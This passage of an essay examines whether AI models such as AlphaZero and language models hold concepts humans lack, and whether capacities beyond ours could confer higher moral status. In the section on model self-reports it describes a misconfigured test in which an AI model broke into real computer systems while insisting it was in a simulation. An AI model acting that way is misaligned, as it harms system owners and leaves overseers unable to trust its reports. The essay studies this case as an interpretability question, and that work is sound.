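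Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out what information the networks were using. Body-mass index did little better than guessing, at 55%, and the patients' diseases reached only 61%. Removing information about bone density or showing the networks only part of the image made little difference. The researchers also filtered some X-rays until the doctors on the team could no longer recognize them as X-rays, and the networks still performed well.

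Later work explains part of this. In 2023, John Burns and colleagues reduced chest X-rays to counts of the pixels at each brightness level, which removed all the shapes. A simple program could still distinguish Black patients from white ones, scoring about 77% on the same measure. In 2024, William Lotter reported that the networks' predictions depended partly on how hospitals had taken and processed the images, which differed between groups of patients. So some of what the networks detected may have come from the imaging rather than the patients' bodies.

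The networks can do something doctors cannot, and nobody has fully explained how. But this seems to be a stronger form of a capacity humans already have. Radiologists also sort images by differences in brightness and texture, though their eyes are less sensitive and they learn from far fewer examples.

Gichoya and colleagues trained the networks on images labelled with patients' race, a category that people had invented and hospitals had recorded. Labels can help us discover that a machine detects something we can't, but only if somebody has already recorded that thing. Researchers have to work without labels to find a distinction that nobody has thought of.

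### New ideas in chess

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted chess concepts from it without knowing beforehand what they would be, and taught them to four grandmasters. Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describes the method in detail.

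When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, given by a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the ideas that separated them were ones the program had learned late. (The preprint says that such a lead gives an expected score of 68%, but the usual formula gives 61%.)
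2. In each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences that it had considered and rejected. They looked for weights that gave the preferred sequence the higher score at every step, using as few large weights as possible.
3. They tested whether each concept could be taught. An early version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the final one, trained on positions that illustrated the concept. If it did not then improve on new positions of the same kind, they dropped the concept.
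4. They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from strong human games, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games.

The third step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than one in fifty. Schut and colleagues also found a more general sign that AlphaZero's games contained something new. In one late layer of the network, positions from those games produced about 5% more independent directions than positions from human games, although the two sets were almost equally varied as inputs.

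The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one position, most players would use a rook to continue their attack on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood such plans, so this was not strong uncontainability, in which they could not have recognised the plan as good even after a full explanation.

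Schut and colleagues tested only four players. They compared each player's results before and after the lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Agreeing with AlphaZero more often also doesn't prove that a player has the same concept. The grandmasters might have learned something simpler, such as considering quiet moves for longer.

The preprint concludes that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond ours but is not beyond human grasp. This is true of what the grandmasters learned, but the method had already removed nearly every candidate that another network could not learn quickly, and we don't know whether grandmasters could have learned those. Many of them were probably useless, as some applied to only one position. But if AlphaZero had an idea that no human could learn, the method could easily have removed it too.

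The surviving concepts seem to be new knowledge rather than a new capacity, because the grandmasters used the same ability to understand chess that they had always had. The concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break people's usual rules for when each idea applies. Schut and colleagues suggest that players learn early which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero never acquired these habits.

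The study is still an important advance on the X-ray research, because nobody had to label the concepts beforehand or name them afterwards. The grandmasters learned them from examples, so people can sometimes learn an idea from a machine before anyone can describe it.

### Xeno-representations

Chess concepts that grandmasters can learn in an afternoon are fairly close to human concepts. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models also use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these distinctions *xeno-representations*.

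They define three sets. *M* contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. *H* contains those members of *M* that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a request is harmful. *X* contains the rest of *M*. Every xeno-representation is in *X* by definition, but *X* could be empty.

It is also vague about time. A concept that is not available to humans today may be available next year, just as grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts. McGinn's cognitive closure is much stricter, because it requires that a mind could never form the concept. Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that any xeno-representation would be permanently closed to us, and they hope researchers will eventually understand some.

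The argument that there is room for such representations relies on counting the possible properties of a model's internal states. A property here is any way of dividing the states into those that have it and those that don't. If there are three possible states, there are eight properties, because each state can either have a property or lack it, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. With *N* states there are 2ᴺ properties.

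If there are infinitely many states, some properties have no finite description, by Cantor's diagonal argument. We can number every description, starting with the shortest, and number a series of states too. We can then define a property that state 1 has exactly when description 1 does not apply to it, state 2 has exactly when description 2 does not apply to it, and so on. This property differs from every described property in at least one state, so none of the descriptions defines it.

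A real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has finitely many states, and somebody could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, but point out that the list could be far too long to be useful. Even ten artificial neurons that can only be on or off have 1,024 possible states, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits.

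### What the counting argument leaves open

The counting argument is about possible distinctions, and the model uses almost none of them. There are also infinitely many temperatures, and more ways to divide them up than anyone could describe, but a thermostat only separates temperatures below 20°C from the rest. The counting argument is no more evidence of alien concepts in language models than in thermostats.

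A network's structure can rule out nearly all the distinctions possible with the ten neurons. Suppose that another neuron, as is usual, gives each of the ten a weight, adds up the weights of the active ones and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Across all possible weights and thresholds, it can make fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible distinctions. A larger network could make many more of them, but training still selects only those that help with its task.

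A more basic problem is that every distinction a trained model uses has a finite description. The model is a program and a file of numbers, both finite, so we can describe any distinction it draws as the one that this program draws at this point in its calculation. The properties that, by Cantor's argument, we can't describe are therefore all ones the model doesn't use.

That description might be hundreds of gigabytes long, and nobody would understand the distinction by reading it. We therefore need to know whether there is a much shorter description that a person could understand, and we can't find that out by counting. Pierucci and colleagues agree that researchers have to determine by experiment whether trained models contain xeno-representations.

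### Finding something before understanding it

Their most useful idea for such experiments is to separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Identifying it means being able to locate it, tell when it is active and predict what will happen if we change it. Interpreting it means using human concepts to say what it represents.

Researchers can sometimes both identify something in a model and interpret it. Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in language models' internal activity that corresponds to refusing a request. Removing it made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. But we can also identify something without interpreting it, as Jurine and Spallanzani did when they blocked bats' ears with wax.

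Pierucci and colleagues suggest three signs of a xeno-representation:

1. Researchers can find the same internal structure again and again in a range of contexts.
2. Changing the structure changes the model's calculations or behaviour in a specific way.
3. Attempts to say what it means give weak or inconsistent answers, although the structure itself stays the same.

Researchers already have methods for checking the first two. For example, they can compare the effect of changing the structure with that of a random change of the same size, to make sure they haven't just disrupted the model. This matters because a structure can be active whenever a topic comes up and still have little influence on what the model does.

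The third sign is much less reliable, because an inconsistent interpretation may be the interpreter's fault. Before Nanda and colleagues thought of rotations, the numbers inside their network might have looked meaningless, even though the network used them to get every sum right. After that, anyone who had learned some trigonometry could understand the network's method. A structure can also be hard to label because it mixes several ordinary concepts. As with the pebbles, we could never rule out every ordinary explanation.

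Pierucci and colleagues give many hypothetical examples of xeno-representations. In one, a single feature inside a model responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids the expected final chord, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a program. We might say that they all overturn an expectation, but the feature could represent something more precise that they share.

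This example is plausible, though people could probably learn the concept it suggests from enough examples. Another example is weaker. Pierucci and colleagues ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a model represents both as points in the same space, there must be a point midway between them, but that point may not correspond to any meaningful concept. As they acknowledge, the midpoint matters only if the model uses it.

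They do not claim to have found a xeno-representation, and nobody else seems to have demonstrated one either. They think this may be because of how researchers search. Most methods start with a human concept, such as deception, and look for a matching structure inside the model. Even when researchers start with the structure, they often judge their success by whether they can give it a sensible label. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of examples as proof that none exist, but it is not evidence that they do.

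Programs that learn to cooperate with each other may be a better place to look for such a capacity than language models, which learn mainly from human writing and so should be expected to share many of our concepts. Satwik Kottur and colleagues found that such programs could develop codes that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. In another study, programs that started with human language drifted away from it when their training rewarded only success at a task. But a code that is hard to interpret can still express ordinary ideas.

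### Do models converge on the same representations?

If all capable minds come to represent the world in much the same way, AI systems may have few concepts that humans lack. AlphaZero provides some evidence of such convergence. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network, although it was trained without human games. Some of the same ideas were probably useful to both humans and AlphaZero because both played to win under the same rules.

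Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this happens much more generally. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks come to represent reality in similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They tested this by checking whether two networks treat the same things as similar. For example, if a vision model groups a photograph of a beach with photographs of harbours and lakes, a language model with similar representations would group the captions the same way. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

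According to Pierucci and colleagues' summary, Gröger, Wen and Brbić challenged the hypothesis in 2026 by correcting similarity measures for model size. They found much weaker evidence that the models' representations were converging overall, but the representations still matched in which things were close neighbours. Similarly, two people's maps of a city might show the same shops next door to each other but put the districts in different places.

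This leaves a weaker form of convergence, which is still some evidence that different networks pick up on the same features of the world. But it doesn't show that humans can understand those features. Many species of shark can sense electric fields, but humans can't. Two AI models could likewise both make a distinction that no human has ever made. Convergence would count against xeno-representations only if it included humans, as it partly did in chess.

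### What a model can put into words

We might learn about a language model's unfamiliar concepts from its own reports. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a way to find the representations that a language model could report. Their method, the Jacobian Lens, identifies patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in the model's output. They call the set of these patterns J-space and compare it to a global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness makes some information available to many of the brain's processes at once.

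J-space occupies only part of the model's activity, and the activity outside it is not necessarily alien. The blind men in Dallenbach's experiments could not say how they sensed a wall, but psychologists found an ordinary explanation. Much of what a language model can't report may be just as easy to describe once someone has studied it.

The model's reports may also be wrong. Pierucci and colleagues discuss a misconfigured test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 broke into real computer systems. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making the situation clearer did not reliably stop it, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed only from what it had written. Pierucci and colleagues don't treat this as a sign of a xeno-representation, since "simulation" is a human concept, but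 the case suggests that asking a model about its concepts can't replace examining them.

Another method, the natural language autoencoder, measures how much is lost when a model's internal activity is put into words. It turns the model's internal state into a written description, then tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. If the rebuilt state closely matches the original, the description has captured nearly everything. If it doesn't, the missing part might include something for which we have no concept, or the description might be too short. For example, a paragraph about a photograph of a family on a beach leaves out too much detail to reproduce every pixel, even though the scene is familiar.

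## Could a capacity we cannot describe give its bearer a higher moral status?

If researchers found a capacity with no human counterpart, they would still have to ask whether it made a moral difference. Most people think some capacities do. They would kill a fly but not a child, and would probably explain this by what a child can feel and think. Some philosophers suspect that a being with capacities beyond ours could matter more than we do, for reasons we could never understand.

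A being has moral *standing* if it counts morally in its own right, not only because it is useful or dear to somebody. Moral *status* is comparative. If a firefighter can save either a man or a cat from a burning house and ought to save the man, this may be because the man has higher status.

### Personhood as a threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that anything could have a higher moral status than a person. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (Buchanan, 2009), he takes a person to be a being that can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and answer for its own actions. He assumes that all persons have the same moral status.

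On this view, personhood is a threshold, so once people can reason about what to do, how well they reason makes no difference to their moral status. We don't think that a woman who reasons brilliantly has a stronger right not to be killed than a brother who reasons poorly. If somebody improved her reasoning further, Buchanan would expect her to be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher moral status.

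He accepts that this might be a failure of his imagination. But he thinks anyone who believes in a higher status should be able to say what a being would need in order to have it, and he asks why nobody can describe such statuses if they exist.

Nicholas Agar (2013), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, defends the possibility of post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons. He first questions whether personhood has to be the last threshold. Thomas Douglas calls a threshold *strong* if no improvement beyond it makes any difference, and *weak* if moderate improvements make no difference but larger ones could. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two intermediate students may differ considerably in how well they speak Spanish, but a much better speaker would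 belong in the advanced class. Perhaps all human persons are in the intermediate class. We cannot tell from their equality whether the threshold of personhood is weak or strong, because no human is far enough above it.

Stan Husi goes further and finds strong thresholds implausible. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, summarises his reasoning. Under a strong threshold, a being can lose its status as a person by losing a little rationality, but it can never raise its status, however much rationality it gains. Husi thinks this asymmetry needs a justification. Voting ages have a similar asymmetry, since a teenager one day short of eighteen may be unable to vote, while a woman of ninety gets no more votes than one of eighteen. But a voting age is a convention, and Buchanan does not think moral equality is one.

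Agar also has to explain what a higher status would amount to. Persons are supposed to be inviolable, meaning nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit of others, and it is hard to see how any being could be more inviolable than that. He borrows an answer from McMahan (2009), who points out in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that hardly anyone thinks this protection is absolute. Suppose we may kill one innocent person only if nothing else would save about a thousand others from being killed. McMahan imagines beings whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals, and who live longer and are capable of greater well-being. He finds it plausible that we could kill one ordinary person to save only 900 of these beings. To justify killing one of these beings, we might have to save 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

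So we can say fairly precisely what a higher status would be. The difficulty is to say what would earn it.

### The inexpressibility problem

Agar argues, in reply to Buchanan's challenge, that we should expect to be unable to answer it. If a cognitive capacity is what makes someone a post-person, beings who lack that capacity will typically be unable to understand the criterion properly. He calls this the inexpressibility problem, and it is a version of the possession premise restricted to capacities that confer a moral status.

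He argues that if we really understood the kind of practical reasoning that makes someone a post-person, we could do some of it ourselves, however slowly and badly. A being that does it badly still has the capacity, so we would be post-persons too, though not very capable ones. Since we are not post-persons, he concludes that we don't understand this kind of reasoning.

Agar does not apply this to every superior ability. He thinks we can easily imagine someone reading all twenty volumes of the *Oxford English Dictionary* in a few minutes. He also accepts that beings of lower status might notice the effects of the difference even if they could not describe it. They might observe, for instance, that creatures like themselves suffer more often than creatures of another sort, without understanding how the others justify this.

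He compares moral understanding to mathematical understanding. To understand Gödel's incompleteness theorem in the sense he means, a person must be able to write down the key steps of the proof, not just state that arithmetic is incomplete.

The comparison helps Agar less than he thinks. Someone who cannot prove the theorem may still know what it says and which systems it applies to. More importantly, they can describe the capacity they lack, which is the ability to prove it. Buchanan is asking where the threshold is, not asking anyone to reason like a post-person, and people can often describe a threshold they have not reached.

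Agar could choose a learner who is further behind. A child who can only add has no idea what a proof is, so she could not describe the ability to prove Gödel's theorem. If post-persons are as far above us as a logician is above her, we may be unable to describe their reasoning even in outline. The gap between us and the next moral status, if there is one, could be that wide, but the comparison gives us no reason to think it is.

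His claim is more plausible about *why* a capacity matters than about what the capacity is. A dog that could list everything people do when they promise, blame each other and apologise would still not see why this gives people a special claim to anything. Similarly, we might learn to describe a post-person's capacity from its results, as Griffin described echolocation, and see no more moral importance in it than in a shark's electric sense.

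We would be unable to describe higher moral statuses whether they exist but are inexpressible or don't exist at all, so our inability to describe them is not much evidence either way. This weakens Buchanan's argument, but it doesn't support the existence of post-persons, as Agar recognises.

He suggests that we defer to minds without our limits. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999… equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. One easy argument for it is that one third is 0.333…, and three times that is both 1 and 0.999…. A reader can follow every step and still find the result hard to accept, a condition Vlerick and Boudry call psychological closure.

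Mathematicians earn this trust by being right about sums that the rest of us can check. Nobody can consult a post-person, so Agar has to predict what one would say. Even if we met one and it told us that it mattered more than we do, it would have an interest in our believing it. Agar specifies that his post-persons are sincere, but people have sincerely overrated their own importance for most of history.

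### From rocks to a fourth status

Agar uses induction to predict what superior minds would conclude. He starts with three moral statuses that many philosophers recognise. Rocks have zero status. Sentient animals such as sheep, which can feel pleasure and pain, have more, and persons have more still.

Agar then argues that some capacities can improve without limit beyond the human level. His example of a capacity that does have a limit is speaking English, because nobody could do better than know every word and rule. (Mihailov and Dragomir reply that Shakespeare did far more with English than other people who had mastered its grammar and vocabulary. They suggest draughts instead, since computers have worked out how to play it perfectly.) Mathematics has no limit, and Agar thinks that practical reasoning has none either. Since the range from rocks to humans contains three moral statuses, he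 thinks the endless range above humans probably contains at least one more.

Agar calls this argument moderately strong. He compares it with the reasoning behind the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which starts from the only planet known to have intelligent life. He thinks his argument should be stronger because it starts from three cases instead of one.

Mihailov and Dragomir first object that a rock has no moral status at all, rather than a status of zero. Agar assigns rocks a status of zero because "save the person before the rock" is clear advice, whereas nobody would know how to follow advice to save a person before the concept of roundness. Mihailov and Dragomir answer that we can carry a rock out of a fire, but because it has no interests, we can "save" it only metaphorically or for the sake of somebody who values it.

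They seem to be right about rocks, but this does not weaken Agar's argument much. Rocks may have a moral status of zero or no moral status at all, but we owe them nothing either way. Agar mainly needs status to rise from rocks to sheep and again from sheep to persons, and it does so on both descriptions of rocks.

They also object that Agar infers an unknown type from known types, whereas they think induction should normally stay within one type. People searching for extraterrestrial intelligence are looking for further cases of intelligence, which we have already observed, but nobody has observed the moral status of a post-person.

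As a general rule, this is too strict. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight, saw that their properties recurred in a regular pattern, and used a gap in the pattern to predict an unknown metal and estimate its density. Four years later another chemist discovered gallium, which fits the description. Mihailov and Dragomir allow for inferences of this sort, but they object that Agar has no such pattern to extend. If *Homo erectus* had had one moral status and *Homo sapiens* a higher one because of its greater cognitive powers, they would be more willing to believe that still greater powers could bring a still higher status.

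Their best objection is that sentience and practical reason do not lie on one scale. A sheep has moral status because it can feel pain. A person's status is higher because she can reason about what to do, not because she feels more pain. The language school places students in classes by how much Spanish they know, but Agar's categories have no common measure that we could extend upwards.

McMahan's paper suggests an answer Agar could give. Capacities such as self-consciousness and acting for reasons seem to have emerged when evolution strengthened several capacities that animals already had. Strengthening ours might likewise produce a new kind of capacity. But that doesn't make it likely that the new capacity would raise anyone's moral status, because most new capacities don't. Bats evolved echolocation, for example, and nobody thinks this gives them a higher moral status than mice.

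Mihailov and Dragomir add that a few cases are useful only if we know why they turned out as they did. One inhabited planet is enough to make alien life plausible because biologists and astronomers know a good deal about the conditions for life, and those conditions are not unique to Earth. Nobody has a comparable theory of how reasoning ability produces moral status, so two or three categories could be a pattern or a coincidence.

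They even see some evidence against Agar. As people have reasoned more about morality, they have tended to extend equal rights, for example to women and disabled people, and some now want to treat chimpanzees as persons. Better reasoners than us might abolish the ranking instead of adding a rank at the top. Agar could reply that these reforms corrected mistakes about beings whose status had been the same all along. If so, the reforms are evidence that people misjudge status, but they don't help us work out how many statuses there are.

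The induction leaves a fourth status possible but does not make it probable. Gray notes how convenient it would be if persons had the highest status there is, and McMahan finds that idea "too congenial to be true". That convenience is a good reason to distrust our confidence that nothing ranks above us, but it is not evidence that anything does.

### Can anyone describe a candidate?

One way to meet Buchanan's challenge is to describe a capacity that would plausibly earn a higher status. Several philosophers have tried.

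McMahan suspects, like Buchanan, that having more of our existing capacities would not be enough for a higher moral status, so he looks for new ones. Many people think that humans matter more than animals because humans have free will, in the strong sense that nothing that happened earlier settles what they choose. Many philosophers now doubt that anyone has this sort of freedom. McMahan imagines that humans lack it but post-persons have it. Post-persons would then have the capacity that humans wrongly believed set them apart from animals.

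If this is possible, people have formed the concept of a mental capacity they do not have, which is another counterexample to the possession premise. But some people who deny that we have this kind of freedom think the idea makes no sense. If they are right, nobody has a coherent concept of it, and no post-person could have the capacity either.

McMahan's other suggestion is that post-persons might experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view. When a friend's father dies, most of us have to work out how she feels from her face and her words. A post-person would feel her grief and know it was hers. McMahan thinks this could be better for moral agency than empathy is.

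We can describe this capacity by combining familiar parts, as Locke thought we could with complex ideas. We know what grief is and what it is to think about a feeling, though it is hard to imagine having two points of view at once. The capacity differs in kind from any way humans have of finding things out. But a post-person would use it to learn much the same things we try to learn with theory of mind, so judged by its results, it could seem to differ only in degree.

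David DeGrazia describes beings who are much better than us at being moral. In his story, set in 2145, genetic enhancement has produced people who remember far more and reason much better than others. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well under stress as when they have time to think. They give in to temptation so rarely that they regard anyone who does as having a psychological disorder. They see themselves as different in kind from ordinary people, whom they consider haphazard moral agents.

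Humans already do everything on DeGrazia's list, only less reliably, so these are differences in degree, even if the total is impressive. DeGrazia thinks we are hardly in a position to say so, because the beings he describes would have about as much reason to place themselves above us as we have to place ourselves above animals.

Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, concentrates on one of these improvements. People often fail to do what they know they should. In Rakić's example, a man is so tired that he grabs the last seat on a bus ahead of an old or heavily pregnant woman, although he knows he shouldn't. A post-person would always act on his moral judgement. This capacity belongs to the will, so Rakić denies that the criterion for post-persons has to be cognitive or beyond our imagination.

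Post-persons would always act on their moral judgements, and Rakić calls this a qualitative difference from people, but it is hard to see why. Someone who acts on their judgement 99 times out of 100 has only one more lapse than someone who always does, and it would be odd if that lapse put them in different moral categories. Acting on one's judgement is not the same as acting well, since a fanatic may do it without fail. Rakić also argues that post-persons would make better moral judgements than we do, but this doesn't follow from their always acting on them.

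Mihailov and Dragomir also mention Douglas's suggestion that post-persons might be able to take part in a new form of social cooperation. Some philosophers think that persons have their status because they can make agreements and hold each other to them, which sheep cannot do. A form of cooperation that ordinary people could not join might set post-persons apart in the same way. Gray reports a similar analogy from Buchanan, in which bridge players exclude people who can only play Go Fish, a children's card game. But Buchanan thinks that such exclusion would be a conflict of interests between beings of equal status.

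Douglas's candidate comes closest to a capacity that we can't yet describe, because he says what it would be for and leaves open how it would work. It might differ in kind from our capacities, as making agreements differs from anything sheep do, or it might only be cooperation on a larger scale.

None of these proposals helps Agar much. If one of them succeeds, we can describe a criterion for a higher status, and the inexpressibility problem is less general than he thinks. If they all fail, Buchanan still lacks the example he asked for. McMahan himself says that his speculations prove nothing and are only meant to be suggestive.

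### Would greater capacities raise status at all?

Michael Hauskeller sees too little reason to expect enhanced beings to have a higher moral status. He thinks talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacities that we find morally relevant. Rocks have no moral status because they can't feel or think, so nothing we do makes a difference to them.

If Hauskeller is right, we can ask what new kinds of harm any new capacity would expose its bearer to. Creatures that feel pain can suffer cruelty, and those that also make plans and agreements can suffer from wrecked plans and broken promises. The ability to factor enormous numbers mentally would not obviously expose a being to any new kind of harm. Sharing its friends' grief would, because anyone who hurt one of its friends would also hurt the being itself.

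A being with a capacity that humans lack might also be vulnerable to harms that humans cannot suffer. In that case, we could seriously harm it without knowing. We might still notice that it tried hard to avoid certain things, just as researchers could see what a shark attacked even though they could not sense electric fields themselves.

Gray also connects status with vulnerability, and concludes that enhancement would *lower* status. He expects technology to give enhanced people direct control over their moods and let them dampen their pain. Because they would be harder to hurt, he argues, their status would be below ours. This seems to prove too much. A naturally calm woman suffers less from an insult than an anxious one, but few people would say she matters less. Still, Gray's argument gives us a reason not to assume that more capacity always means more status.

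Post-persons could also have priority over us without having a higher moral status. DeGrazia tentatively prefers a view on which all sentient beings have the same moral status. As Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, this view still allows that some beings are owed more because they have more or stronger interests. For example, we should normally save a human before a dog because the human has more to lose. Post-persons with richer and longer lives might have more to lose than we do, and we could understand this.

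Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* distinguishes three possibilities. A being might have so much more of whatever matters in humans that it differs from us in kind. It might have just enough more to deserve greater weight in practice while remaining formally our equal. More radically, it might have entirely new capacities that we can't conceive of, and these might ground a higher kind of standing. Agar's argument requires the last possibility, but most of what people fear from superior beings, such as losing out to them whenever interests conflict, could result from the other two.

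### Something other than consciousness

DeGrazia's preferred view starts from sentience, and many people would say that a being that feels nothing can't matter for its own sake. Geoffrey Lee (2018), in *Alien subjectivity and the importance of consciousness*, questions whether consciousness is that important and argues that alien minds might have something else that matters as much. This would rank neither them nor us above the other, so Lee's argument, unlike Agar's, doesn't depend on extending a scale of moral status upwards.

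Suppose we met aliens who built cities, mourned their dead and had a word, *zil*, for the condition they thought made their lives worth living. Suppose also that, after long study, we concluded that they had no conscious experiences. We could describe what *zil* does in their brains and how they behave when they lose it, but we would probably not see why losing it was bad, since it doesn't feel like anything. The aliens could likewise read everything humans have written about pain and not understand why it matters to us, since pain doesn't involve *zil*.

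This is easier to accept for someone who thinks that consciousness is a physical process in the brain. Brains process information in many ways, and an alien brain might do something that resembles our process in some respects and not in others. Whether to call the result "conscious" could then depend partly on how we use the word, and it would be strange if the aliens' moral status depended on that. Someone who thinks that consciousness is a basic feature of the world, beyond anything physical, can say that we have it, the aliens lack it, and nothing else could substitute for it.

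A critic who asks what could be bad about a state that nobody feels is assuming that feeling is what counts. The aliens could ask the same question about anything without *zil*. But this does not show that *zil* matters, because somebody could also make up a word for whatever a thermostat has when the room is at the right temperature, and insist that only prejudice stops us from caring about it.

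We would have more reason to take the aliens seriously than the thermostat, because they can reflect on *zil*, argue about it, and give up other things to protect it. On Buchanan's view, this might be all we needed to know. If the aliens could give us reasons and hold us to account, they would be persons, and we could owe them the same respect as any other person without understanding *zil*.
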